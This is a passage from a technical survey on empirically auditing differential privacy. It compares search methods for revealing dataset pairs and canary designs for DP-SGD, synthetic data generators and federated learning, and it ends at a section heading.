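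In this case, the alignment argument from the previous section shows that the limit of 0.45 is loose. That limit matches an alignment that shifts the threshold noise by 1 and each answer's noise by up to 2, since 1/20 + 4 × 2/20 = 0.45. With only four answers, leaving the threshold noise alone and shifting each answer's noise by at most 1 gives a smaller total of 4/20, so the true ε is at most 0.2.

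It is also no lower than 0.2. Suppose two answers lie far below the threshold, two lie far above it, and S contains only the output that gets all four wrong. If the answers are 60 away from the threshold in D and 61 away in D′, the loss is 0.199. But this output occurs only once in about 2.7 million runs on D, and DP-Finder considers only outputs with a probability of at least 1%. At that probability, pairs of the same kind give a loss of about 0.177, close to the 0.173 that DP-Finder found. The proof was therefore loose by a factor of more than two, and most of the remaining gap came from the 1% rule rather than a failure of the optimiser.

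### Searching without source code: the Gaussian-process bandit

A tester who sees only outputs cannot hold the noise fixed or make the code differentiable, and so has no gradient to use. Kong and colleagues use a method that needs only the measured scores. Their library can search for datasets by random search, grid search or a Gaussian-process bandit, which uses earlier results to choose the next pair.

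A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. Under this model, similar inputs usually have similar values, and the correlation between values falls as the inputs move apart. After a few measurements, the model gives a best guess for the value at every untested input, with a standard deviation that measures the guess's uncertainty. As an input moves away from the tested ones, the guess shifts from the measured values towards a default value, and the uncertainty grows.

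Suppose the model starts with a guess of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for every pair, and a first test gives a score of 0.5, treated as exact for simplicity. For a similar pair, with a correlation of 0.8 to the tested one, the guess becomes 0.4 and the standard deviation falls to 0.18. For a very different pair, with a correlation of 0.1, the guess becomes 0.05 and the standard deviation stays at about 0.30.

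To choose the next pair to test, the bandit commonly adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each pair's predicted score and picks the pair with the highest total. (The name "bandit" comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.) With a multiple of 2, the similar pair gets 0.76 and the distant one 0.65, so the program tests the similar pair. With a multiple of 4, the totals are 1.12 and 1.24, so it tests the distant one. A larger multiple therefore leads to more trials on unfamiliar pairs and fewer on improving a good result. After each trial, the program updates the model with the new score. Kong and colleagues use Google's Vizier software for this.

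The method relies on similar datasets having similar losses. This is reasonable when the loss grows steadily with the size of a record, but wrong for a count that wraps round from 255 to 0, because losses for counts around 200 can't be used to predict the loss at 256.

### What the comparison of finders shows

Kong and colleagues combined the three finders with four testers. The hockey-stick tester trains a classifier to distinguish outputs on D from outputs on D′, then uses the classifier's accuracy to compute a lower bound on the hockey-stick divergence. The other three use a histogram, the Rényi divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of smooth functions of the output.

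They report two experiments. In the first, they gave each tester a pair on which the mechanism was known to violate its claim and counted detections in ten runs. In the second, they had the finders propose the pairs and recorded the average number of trials before a detection, up to a maximum of 50. The table shows both sets of results for the hockey-stick tester, with 500,000 samples per test. "Never" means that none of the ten searches succeeded.

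| Faulty mechanism | Known pair, ε = 0.01: detections in 10 | Known pair, ε = 1: detections in 10 | Bandit trials, ε = 0.01 | Random trials, ε = 0.01 | Grid trials, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, Laplace noise scaled by exact count | 9 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Average, Laplace noise scaled by noisy count | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Average, Gaussian noise scaled by exact count | 0 | 10 | Never | Never | Never |
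| Average, Gaussian noise scaled by noisy count | 5 | 0 | 19.1 | 45.6 | Never |
| Sparse vector, releases the noisy answer | 0 | 0 | Never | Never | Never |
| Sparse vector, missing factor c | 0 | 10 | Never | Never | Never |
| Sparse vector, never stops, no noise on the answers | 0 | 10 | Never | Never | Never |
| Sparse vector, never stops | 0 | 10 | Never | Never | Never |

Wherever the tester failed on the known pair at ε = 0.01, all three finders failed too. This is expected, because the tester could fail to detect the violation even if a finder proposed an excellent pair. The five rows with a 0 in the first column of results therefore cannot be used to compare the finders. The other testers did little better on the sparse vector mechanisms at this ε. The Rényi tester detected none of them, and the MMD tester made only three detections in 120 runs, all for the version with the missing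 factor.

The choice of ε explains much of this. For the sparse vector version with no noise on the answers, StatDP found the pair of ten 1s against five 0s and five 2s. Whenever the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 2, the second dataset gives an output that the first can never produce. If the threshold is 1 and its noise has scale 2/ε, this happens in 39% of runs at ε = 1 but only 0.5% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 1, the hockey-stick tester detected three of the four sparse vector faults every time on the known pairs, so ε = 1 would have been a better setting for comparing finders. Kong and colleagues did run the bandit at ε = 1 in a separate experiment, and it needed far fewer trials when each test had more samples, but they did not compare it with random search there.

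An average with Laplace noise shows the opposite pattern when the mechanism divides the sum by the exact number of records, n, but sets the noise scale from a private estimate of n. At ε = 0.01, the noise on that estimate has scale 200, so the estimate is often in the hundreds even when the dataset holds one record. The noise on the average is then far too small, and most small datasets reveal the fault.

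That leaves three rows that test the finders. The average with Laplace noise scaled by the exact count is too easy, since every finder succeeded almost immediately. With Laplace noise scaled by a noisy count, random search needed an average of 1.5 trials, the bandit 2.5 and the grid 30.2. Random search's average means that about two in three random pairs exposed the fault, so the bandit had almost no room to do better. The grid was slow, presumably because its fixed order starts with pairs that don't expose the fault.

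With this tester, the bandit clearly succeeds only on the Gaussian version with a noisy count, where it averages 19.1 trials against 45.6 for random search. Given the limit of 50 trials, random search's average implies that each random pair has roughly a 1 in 260 chance of success. But the tester detects this fault only about half the time even on a known bad pair. The bandit returns to promising regions, so the tester gets several chances at similar pairs, while random search moves on after one. Some of the bandit's advantage may come from this repetition rather than from finding better pairs.

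With the Rényi tester, random search was faster on both mechanisms that use a noisy count, averaging 3.6 trials against 9.5 with Laplace noise and 1.2 against 3.6 with Gaussian noise. With the MMD tester, all three finders had the same averages on these two mechanisms, 12.3 and 47.3 trials. Three different searches are unlikely to match exactly, so the published table may contain an error. Kong and colleagues say that optimisation is sometimes decisive for finding a bug. Their table supports this in at most one case, using an average of ten searches reported without a margin of error.

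González and colleagues provide further evidence that the testers were the bottleneck. They kept the pair fixed at {0} and {0, 1} and changed only the width of the smooth functions that the MMD tester uses. Detections of the Gaussian average scaled by the exact count rose from none in ten runs to all ten, while detections of the version with a noisy count fell from five runs to one. A finder that relied on these scores would therefore have been guided more by the tester's settings than by the pairs.

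Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Kong and colleagues allow each test a failure probability of 1/3 and run up to 50 tests per search without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would reduce the limit for each test to 1/150. Their testers raised no false alarms on the correct mechanisms in their experiments, probably because the bounds are cautious, but the stated error rate does not cover a search of this length.

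### Optimising the output set and the privacy parameters

Some tools use optimisation but take the datasets from elsewhere. *DP-Opt* (Niu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the same patterns of query answers as StatDP and optimises the cut-off that decides which outputs belong to the output set. This improves on DP-Sniper, which fixes how probable that set should be. DP-Opt maximises the lower confidence bound on the loss instead of the estimate itself. A rare output with a high but uncertain loss therefore scores badly, so the program needs no fixed rule such as DP-Finder's 1% minimum.

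The resulting bounds were up to 9.42 times higher than DP-Sniper's, and the average runtime fell by 19.2%. For example, the histogram with noise of scale ε instead of 1/ε has a true ε of 10 when the claimed ε is 0.1. DP-Sniper's bound stopped at 4.6, the maximum that its fixed probability of 1% allows, while the new method's bound reached 10. Both methods used datasets from the same list, so the whole improvement came from the output set.

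*Group and Attack* describes Delta-Siege, a tool that searches over ε and δ together. Many mechanisms turn the requested ε and δ into a single noise level, so different requests can produce the same algorithm. For example, a common formula for the Gaussian mechanism sets the standard deviation to √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε when the sensitivity is 1. This gives 4.84 both for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 and for ε = 0.78 and δ = 0.001. Correct code must satisfy both guarantees, so a tester can look for a violation of whichever is easier to refute. The worst pair of datasets can depend on δ, as in the survey example, so this choice also affects which datasets are worth testing.

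Delta-Siege outperformed earlier tools in 84% of cases and found vulnerabilities, several of them previously unknown, in most of the software frameworks tested. Its grouping of ε and δ is separate from the choice of datasets, so a tester could combine it with a fixed list, random pairs or a bandit. The 84% therefore reflects better use of the privacy parameters and is not evidence that optimisation finds better pairs.

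Recent work on general mechanisms has mostly focused on the tester. Shi and Ma fix one pair of datasets because they think checking every pair is feasible only with access to the mechanism's internals. Neither González and colleagues nor Cebere and colleagues optimise their pairs. Gradient-based search has continued in machine learning, where *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises the inserted records.

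### When optimisation beats random search

Optimisation should help most when the loss rises steadily towards the worst pair and the datasets have many numbers to adjust. Suppose a mechanism releases ten numbers, each with Laplace noise of scale 10, and one person can change each number by up to 1. The pair ε at δ = 0 is the total absolute change divided by 10, so its maximum is 1. If a random search draws each change uniformly between −1 and 1, the average pair ε is 0.5. The best of 50 pairs will be about 0.7 and the best of 1,500 about 0.78. Only 1 pair in 3.6 million reaches 0.9. An optimiser that follows the gradient moves all ten changes to their limits, because increasing the size of any of them increases the loss.

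But the tester can solve the same problem more simply by drawing each change as either −1 or 1. Every pair then has the maximum ε of 1, and the search ends on the first try. For noisy max with five equal counts, there are 32 such combinations, and the five that lower one count and raise the others are nearly worst-case. A random search over all 32 would need about six tries on average to find one of these five. Comparing optimisation with uniformly random pairs therefore makes it look more useful than it is. Optimisation is most useful when the best changes are not at the extremes, or when the starting values also matter, as they do for above-threshold.

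Random search works just as well as optimisation when revealing pairs are common. For this reason, Bichsel and colleagues suggest it for larger programs, where optimisation becomes too slow. Random search is also easy to run in parallel, and it doesn't get stuck at a local maximum, a pair that is better than all similar pairs but worse than some distant one. DP-Finder's 50 starts reduce this risk but don't remove it.

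Neither method can be expected to find a fault that has no visible effect on nearby pairs, such as one that only a single dataset triggers. Both can also miss a leak in a branch of the code that none of the sampled runs enters, which may be why DP-Finder missed the fault in the running-sum mechanism that CheckDP caught. Taking more samples can reveal such a branch if the datasets being tested have a small chance of reaching it, but not if only other datasets can reach it.

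## Hand-crafted canaries for machine learning

When a mechanism trains a model, each run requires training a model in full, so testing many pairs of datasets soon takes too much compute. Jagielski and colleagues trained 2,000 models to test a single pair, half to choose the output set and half to compute the bound. At one minute per model, scoring 50 pairs this way would take 69 days. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) used 3,000 GPU hours on the simplest attack they tried.

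Fifty pairs would also be a tiny fraction of those possible. A 28-by-28 greyscale image, like those in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values, and the MNIST training set holds 60,000 such images. Lu and colleagues conclude that enumeration and symbolic search, which work for short lists of query answers, are impossible for large training sets.

Testers therefore usually keep the dataset as it is and design only the canary, the one record that differs. They train many models with the canary and many without it, and give each model a score that should be higher when the canary was present, such as how well the model predicts the canary's label. They then compute an empirical ε from the two sets of scores in the usual way.

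The privacy guarantee covers every dataset, so a tester can choose the other records as well as the canary. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters, so the tester can choose those too. The proof depends only on the length of the gradients, not on where they come from, so a tester with access to the training code can insert a gradient directly instead of a record. Audits also differ in what the tester sees, which matters as much as what the tester inserts. Some use the model after every step, and others use only the finished model.

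### The worst case for DP-SGD, and why records fall short of it

In one step of DP-SGD on the full dataset, the canary adds its clipped gradient g to a sum that also receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC in every direction. This shifts the centre of the output distribution by |g|, so the earlier formula for Gaussian noise applies with μ = |g|/(σC). Clipping limits |g| to C, so a canary is worst-case under add/remove when its clipped gradient has length C, which gives μ = 1/σ.

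A tester can subtract the other gradients only if they have the exact batch and the model at that step. Otherwise, the other gradients act as extra noise, so the simplest worst case is one where they contribute nothing.

Over T steps on the full dataset, μ becomes √T · |g|/(σC). With 100 steps, σ = 5 and δ = 0.00001, ε is 10.0 for a canary whose gradient has length C, 4.4 for one with half that length, and 2.0 for one with a quarter of it.

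Real records often fall short in this way. In logistic regression with two classes, a record with features x and label y (0 or 1) has the gradient (p − y)x, where p is the model's predicted probability of label 1. Suppose x has length C and the label is 1. When p = 0.5, the gradient has length C/2. Once training has raised p to 0.9, the length is only C/10, so the canary is harder to detect.

Neural networks add further difficulties. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) found that the gradient length of a typical canary varied during training and between architectures. At the start of training, it was much smaller in a small convolutional network than in a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier. The gradient's direction can also change from step to step, so that early and late contributions partly cancel. In addition,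 no single record can make all the other records' gradients vanish.

A gradient canary avoids these problems, but there may be no record that would produce it. In this way it resembles a dominating pair. A high result shows that the noise step leaks as much as the proof allows, but it doesn't show that this model would leak that much on a pair of real datasets.

### Poisoned records

The first canaries for DP-SGD came from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training records to change a model's behaviour. A standard attack puts a small white square in the corner of some images and gives them a false label. Jagielski and colleagues found that gradient clipping makes this attack almost ineffective. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it gave an empirical ε of at most 0.11 even when they clipped gradients without adding noise.

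The logistic regression formula shows why standard attacks fail. They make the error p − y large, which lengthens the gradient, but clipping removes any length beyond C. Past that point, only the gradient's direction matters. Jagielski and colleagues therefore looked for the direction in which the ordinary data vary least, because a change in that direction is easiest to distinguish from the effects of other records. Their method, ClipBKD, finds this direction with a singular value decomposition, scales the new record to a typical length, and gives it the label with the lowest predicted probability.

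They inserted 1, 2, 4 or 8 copies of this record and kept the best result. If k records differ, ε-differential privacy allows a privacy loss of up to kε, so the measured loss must be divided by k. Extra copies make the canary easier to detect but lower the highest possible result. With 500 runs per dataset, this maximum falls from 4.54 for one copy to 0.57 for eight.

On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, ClipBKD gave an empirical ε of 0.46 for a small neural network with a claimed ε of 4. An attack using an ordinary record gave 0.04. Most results were still below the claimed ε by a factor of 6 to 12.

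Part of that gap came from the random starting parameters. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST with no noise and a clipping length of 1, ClipBKD reached the ceiling of 4.54 when every run started from the same parameters, but only 0.42 with the usual random start. The DP-SGD analysis gives no finite ε for this training.

Lu and colleagues extended poisoning to other kinds of model. They first work out which change to a record would move an ordinary, non-private version of the model furthest, keeping the record within the range that the mechanism allows. The best change depends on the model:

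- For logistic regression, they estimate how much a record would shift the fitted coefficients and adjust the record to increase that shift.
- Naive Bayes stores an average for each class and the share of records in each class. They take a record near a corner of the data's range and flip its label, which changes both.
- In their random forest, the records affect only the majority label in each leaf. They flip the label of the most isolated record, because it is the most likely to share a leaf with few others and tip the majority.

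These recipes approximate a worst-case neighbour of the given dataset, but that dataset may itself be far from the worst one. They also assume that the private model behaves on average like the non-private one. Lu and colleagues found that ClipBKD weakens as the data become more evenly spread in all directions, because no direction then has unusually low variance.

### Gradient canaries and the empty dataset

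A low result for a poisoned record may mean that DP-SGD leaks less than its proven bound, or that the canary is weak. Nasr and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with six attacks of increasing strength.

The weakest attack adds an ordinary record to the training data and measures the trained model's loss on it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a claimed ε of 4, the attack detected the record in 1.7% of the runs that included it and falsely reported it in 0.2% of the others. The ratio of these two rates corresponds to an ε of 2.1, but the lower bound on ε after 1,000 trials was only 0.31.

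The second attack replaces the ordinary record with a crafted one. Nasr and colleagues trained several models of their own, then altered an image until those models did as badly on it as possible. Using this image raised the empirical ε on every dataset, to within about a factor of ten of the claimed value. The third attack also uses the intermediate models, and the fourth redesigns the record as training proceeds. The fifth inserts a gradient directly. This is a realistic threat in federated learning, where participants send gradients instead of records.

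The sixth attack also controls the rest of the dataset. As Cebere and colleagues describe it, one dataset is empty and the other holds only the canary, and the learning rate is zero at any step whose batch leaves the canary out. No other gradients interfere, and the steps without the canary add no noise to the model. The result matched the theoretical limit, so nobody can prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD without restricting the attacker. On MNIST with a claimed ε of 2, the weakest attack had detected almost nothing, so most of the gap between the two attacks came from the canary and the tester's access.

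Pradhan and colleagues object to the zero learning rate because it discounts the effect of subsampling. In ordinary training, the steps without the canary do add noise.

In 2023, Nasr and several new co-authors came close to the theoretical limit with ordinary datasets. According to Cebere and colleagues, this audit inserted crafted gradients and no longer controlled the data, the batches or the learning rate. It still needed every intermediate model, because it measured the leak at individual steps and then calculated the total for the whole training run.

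The 2023 work also popularised a different way of turning scores into ε. The general method used so far has a low ceiling: 5.60 for Nasr and colleagues' 1,000 trials, and a result of 10 would take more than 80,000 runs on each dataset even with perfect guesses. The newer method assumes that the output distributions differ like two normal distributions of equal width. It takes upper confidence limits for the false positive and false negative rates, FPR and FNR, and calculates

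μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

then converts μ to ε with the earlier formula for Gaussian noise. With 100 models on each side and perfect guesses, the general method gives 3.28 and the Gaussian one about 21. The extra comes entirely from the assumed shape. The assumption holds for the worst case of DP-SGD on full batches, but a programming error can produce a leak of a very different shape.

### Choosing the starting parameters

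Jagielski and colleagues had shown that a fixed starting point helps, but they drew theirs at random. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose it deliberately. They trained a model without privacy on half of the data, then used its parameters as the starting point for DP-SGD on the other half. The model already predicts ordinary records well, so their gradients are small and the gradient of the canary, a blank image, stands out. The tester sees only the finished model.

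On MNIST, five rounds of this preliminary training cut the average length of the clipped gradients at the first step from 1.00 to 0.51. The empirical ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48 at a claimed ε of 10. The table gives the averages over five repetitions for each claimed ε.

| Claimed ε | MNIST, random fixed start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, random fixed start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
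| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

These models were trained on 30,000 images from MNIST or 25,000 from CIFAR-10. When the training set was cut to 1,000 records, the measured ε at a claimed ε of 10 was 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. With 100 records, it was 7.41 and 7.01. Compared with the full training sets, the smaller ones raised the measured ε far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

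Results were also lower with a clipping length of C = 10 than with C = 1 or less. DP-SGD scales its noise to C, so a canary whose gradient has length 1 gives only a tenth of the possible μ when C is 10. Annamalai and De Cristofaro suggest that a smaller ε might be provable for such settings if the attacker sees only the final model.

The gap between these results and the claims is weaker evidence about the canaries than it seems, because each repetition used only 100 models with the canary and 100 without. At a claimed ε of 10 and δ = 0.00001, a perfect canary would have error rates of about 16% on each side. With this many models and a threshold fixed in advance, the confidence limits would lower the typical result to 6.3. At a claimed ε of 1, even a perfect canary would usually give a result of 0.

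Annamalai and De Cristofaro also introduced an error in the other direction by choosing the score threshold on the same models that they used for the bound, which they acknowledge is not strictly valid. The effect may be visible in another of their experiments, which used DP-SGD to train only the last layer of a large image model. The highest bounds in five repetitions were 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28 for claimed ε values of 1, 2 and 4. They attribute these to ordinary variation, but a valid 95% bound should exceed the true ε at most about once in 20 repetitions, and here at least three of 20 exceeded the claimed value.

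The comparison between starting points is more reliable than the absolute figures because these flaws affect both sides. At claims of 4 and 10, the improvement was larger than the variation between repetitions. An audit of small networks trained on full batches took about 16 GPU hours on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Whether the method works as well with subsampling is still unknown.

### Does hiding the intermediate models add privacy?

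The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees the model after every step, but most organisations release only the final one. For convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, researchers have proved that hiding the intermediate models can improve privacy. They have no general proof for neural networks, but tests with poisoned records had given low empirical values of ε. Cebere and colleagues asked whether these values were low because hiding the intermediate models improved privacy or because the canaries were weak.

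Their canary is a gradient of length C that points along a single parameter of the model. The tester fixes the canary before training and never sees an intermediate model. After training, the score is how far that parameter has moved from its starting value.

When the canary enters at every step, the final model is enough for the test because it contains the sum of all T updates. Leaving aside the learning rate, the canary shifts the chosen parameter by TC, while the accumulated noise has standard deviation √T · σC. The ratio of shift to noise is √T/σ, the same μ that a tester would get from seeing every step separately.

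This assumes that the other records barely affect the chosen parameter, which holds in a large network because each gradient spreads its limited length over many parameters. Cebere and colleagues roughly estimate that a batch of 128 records contributes about 0.0001C to each parameter of a network with a million parameters. With 68 parameters and a batch of 400, the estimate is about 6C, which is large enough to hide the canary's effect.

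The experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen parameter gave results that matched the theoretical limit for both networks tested. For a 68-parameter network trained on housing data, a random choice fell short of the limit. Cebere and colleagues got close to it by simulating the training in advance and picking the parameter that changed least. Hiding the intermediate models therefore adds no privacy in the worst case when the canary enters at every step.

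Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained on full batches, so their blank-image canary entered at every step. In that setting, hiding the intermediate models cannot lower the worst-case ε. The remaining gap must come from the limited number of runs, the scoring, or the restriction to gradients that a real image can produce.

The answer changes when the canary is inserted less often. Cebere and colleagues kept the number of insertions at 250 but made them at every step, every 5th step or every 25th step, lengthening the training to match. An attacker who sees every intermediate model can ignore the steps between insertions, so the theoretical limit is the same in all three cases. The final model, however, also contains the accumulated noise from those steps. If inserting a canary at every step gives an ε of 10, inserting it at every 25th step makes the accumulated noise five times as large and would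 reduce ε to about 1.6. The measured results fell below the theoretical limit, and fell further as insertions became rarer.

A better canary might still exist, because changing the model at one step alters the gradients of all the other records at later steps. To test how large this effect could be, Cebere and colleagues inserted a canary only at the first step and also designed the loss function. Their model has one parameter, which the canary shifts by C. At every later step, the other records push the parameter as hard as clipping permits, up if it landed above C/2 and down if it landed below. (The published formula appears to have the sign reversed, since the text describes two distributions that move apart.) The initial difference therefore grows instead of being hidden by later noise.

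With B records in the batch, the push can be as large as BC, while the noise has standard deviation σC. The experiments used batches of 1 to 16 records over 25 steps. When the batch was large relative to σ, the empirical ε was the same after 25 steps as after one, so hiding the intermediate models had not helped. When the batch was small, ε fell at first and then levelled off above zero. In the convex case, it would keep falling towards zero with more steps.

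So the early canaries were weak, and in some settings that explains the whole gap. The evidence that small batches give real extra privacy is less firm, because it rests on one designed loss function that failed to reach the limit, and nobody has proved that this function is the worst. Cebere and colleagues also doubt that a real record could influence the other records as strongly as their construction does. For ordinary networks, the worst pair of actual datasets may therefore leak less than either of their canaries suggests.

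### Canaries for substitution

The DP-SGD audits described here that came after Jagielski and colleagues' audit all compare training with and without one record. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues adapted these methods to the substitution rule, where the tester needs two canaries, one for each dataset. As described earlier, the worst pair has gradients of length C in opposite directions. For ordinary training data, Pradhan and colleagues use Cebere and colleagues' method to pick the parameter that changes least, then insert a gradient of +C for that parameter in one dataset and −C in the other.

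They also built three kinds of canary from records. For each, they started with a record that is difficult for a non-private model and looked for a replacement whose gradient points as nearly as possible in the opposite direction. The first kind changes only the image, the second changes only the label, and the third is a different natural record.

Changing a record's label works particularly well for logistic regression. The gradient is px with label 0 and (p − 1)x with label 1. These gradients always point in opposite directions, and before clipping they differ by x, whatever the model has learned. When a single record is added instead, its gradient shrinks as the model learns it.

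Pradhan and colleagues tested these canaries on the last layer of an image model, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and 2,500 training runs per estimate. The conditions were favourable because training a last layer on fixed features is a form of logistic regression. At high sampling rates, all the canaries gave an empirical ε above the theoretical limit for add/remove, and the gradient canary came closest to the limit for substitution. Someone who poisons the data once, before training begins, can therefore push the privacy loss above the add/remove figure that most software libraries report. The canaries did not noticeably change the model's accuracy.

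The record canaries did worse when batches included each record less often, and they weakened later in training. When Pradhan and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on Purchase-100, no record canary exceeded the add/remove limit, while the gradient canary still tracked the substitution limit. At the lowest sampling rate, the estimates were still rising after 2,500 trainings, so even these results understate the leak.

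The main difficulty is still designing strong records. One approach, used in 2025 work on metagradients, is to optimise the record by computing gradients through the entire training process. The other obstacle is the amount of computation that audits need. In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues judge that audits of DP-SGD that are both efficient and tight are still a long way off, even when the tester has extensive access. They add that recent work has concentrated on testers who insert one record and see only the output, and has neglected slightly stronger testers for whom the results are just as loose.

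### Synthetic data generators

Choosing one record is often not enough when testing a program that generates artificial data. Such a program fits a statistical model to real records under differential privacy and then draws new records from the model. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) audits two implementations of each of three generators. PrivBayes and MST compute noisy counts for combinations of columns. DPWGAN trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones.

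They started with ordinary datasets of 1,000 records. To choose the canary, they used a screening method to pick the 100 most exposed records, then ran a small attack with 64 repetitions on each to find the most detectable one. In four of the six implementations, this revealed an ε far above the claimed value. The programs were reading the list of possible values directly from the data, so a person with a rare value changed what the output could contain.

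That fault hides any smaller one, so Annamalai and colleagues also built pairs in which both datasets have the same possible values. An empty dataset had worked well with DP-SGD, but every implementation here crashed on it, so they used two shared records instead, or four for one version of DPWGAN. They also tried cutting the data to three columns, and repeating the canary so that it appears once in one dataset and twice in the other.

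No single combination was the worst for every implementation. The table lists the worst one for each implementation when the tester can inspect the fitted model, at a claimed ε of 4.

| Implementation | Most revealing datasets | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | Few records, three columns | 4.62 |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | Few records, three columns, repeated canary | 3.35 |
| MST, original competition entry | Few records, all columns, repeated canary | 2.06 |
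| MST, SmartNoise | Few records, all columns, repeated canary | 3.22 |

The first and second rows cover two implementations of the same algorithm. When the tester saw only the synthetic data, repeating the canary raised the result for the Hazy version from 1.38 to 2.64 but left the other at about 4.35. Annamalai and colleagues think the extra processing steps in each program caused this difference. A pair of datasets derived from the published algorithm would miss such differences. The result of 4.62 also exceeds the claimed value, which points to another fault in DataSynthesizer, probably in its preprocessing.

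Even a well-chosen pair of datasets was not enough when the attack was weak. With only the synthetic data, the tester measured an ε of about 0 for both versions of MST on every pair. For the original version of DPWGAN, even access to the fitted model was not enough, and only a gradient canary gave an ε near the claimed 4, at about 3. Each experiment used 10,000 fitted models, with 6,000 available for training the attack, 2,000 for choosing a threshold and 2,000 for the final test.

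The batch size mattered as well as the dataset. The original DPWGAN had passed an expert review and, at the ordinary batch size, all of these tests, whichever records were tried. When Annamalai and colleagues set the batch size to 1, they measured an ε of 35.8 against a claim of 0.1. For small values of ε, the program uses the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so adding one person changes the number of steps. The figure of 35.8 comes from the Gaussian conversion and shows little more than that the attack was almost always right. The general method could not have given more than about 5.6 from the same number of runs, but either figure refutes the claim.

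## Random canaries and many canaries at once

Random canaries need almost no design, unlike crafted ones. A tester can also insert a thousand of them in the same run and test each one, so they can train one model instead of many.

### Why a random direction is good enough

With Gaussian noise, only the length of the changed record matters, so a gradient canary of the full clipped length C reveals as much in a random direction as in any other. The remaining difficulty is the extra noise from the other records.

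*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) points out that a random direction avoids most of this noise automatically. If c is a random direction in d dimensions and v is any fixed vector, the component of v along c has mean 0 and standard deviation |v|/√d. In a model with a million parameters, this standard deviation is a thousandth of the length of v. Random canaries barely affect one another for the same reason. If there are 1,000 of them in this model, each of length 1, the noise along any one canary from the other 999 has a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

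Suppose a mechanism sums million-dimensional vectors of length at most 1 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.54 to each coordinate of the sum. The true ε at δ = 0.000001 is 3.0. The tester inserts 1,000 random canaries, runs the mechanism once, and computes the cosine of the angle between the output and each canary. The output is almost entirely noise, and its length is about 1.54 × √1,000,000 = 1,540. The output's component along an inserted canary averages 1, so the cosine averages 1/1,540, or 0.00065, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

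The tester also needs the distribution of the cosine for a left-out canary, and can derive it from geometry without another run. Such a canary is independent of the output, so its cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.001. The mean cosines for included and left-out canaries differ by 0.65 standard deviations. This equals 1/1.54, the μ of the worst-case pair, which converts to an ε of 3.0.

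The standard error of the average of 1,000 cosines is about 5% of the gap between the means, so one run is enough for a good estimate. In 50 simulations with these settings, Andrew and colleagues' estimates averaged 2.96, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

### Which mechanisms the argument covers

Andrew and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true ε for one mechanism, a single release of a sum of vectors of bounded length with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. The number of canaries must grow with the dimension d, but more slowly than d, and the length of the sum of the real records must grow more slowly than √d.

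If the real records don't meet the condition, the estimate can be much too low. Suppose the dataset in the example also held 10,000 identical records of length 1. Their sum would have a standard deviation of 10 along each canary, compared with 1.54 for the noise. The estimate would fall from 3.0 to about 0.4, even though the true ε would not change.

Laplace noise lacks the symmetry that the argument needs, and this matters far more in high dimensions than in the earlier example with two numbers. Suppose a mechanism releases a million numbers with noise of scale 1, and one person can change them by a total of 1. An attacker can detect a canary with 70% accuracy if it changes only one number, but with barely more than 50% accuracy if it spreads the change over all of them in a random direction.

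Bugs can also break the symmetry. If a programmer forgets to add noise to one of a million parameters, a canary on that parameter would reveal the fault immediately, but the cosine for a random canary would hardly change. A random canary is as good as the worst one only when the code adds equal noise in every direction, which is part of what the tester is checking.

### Estimates for federated learning

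Andrew and colleagues designed the method for federated learning, where training can take weeks and repeating it thousands of times is impractical. They add canary users, each of whom sends the same random update, scaled to the clipping length, whenever they take part. After training, the tester computes the cosine between each canary's update and the final model. If the tester can see every round, the score is instead the highest cosine in any round, and the tester uses a second set of canaries that never take part to measure how high this score gets by chance.

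This method was tested on a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on text from 341,000 users of the website Stack Overflow. Adding 1,000 canaries reduced the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Theoretical ε | Estimate from all rounds | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

The 382 in the first row is above the theoretical limit, so these figures are not lower bounds on ε. Andrew and colleagues describe a low estimate as evidence that this attack would fail, but make no claim about the worst case.

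The estimates from the final model are much lower because each user took part in only one of 2,048 rounds, and the noise from the other rounds hides that user's update, as in Cebere and colleagues' tests with rare insertions. If the final model were the sum of all the noisy rounds, it would contain about 45 (√2,048) times as much noise as the user's round. At the first noise level in the table, that would reduce ε from 300 to about 2.0, close to the estimate of 1.97.

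### Lifted differential privacy

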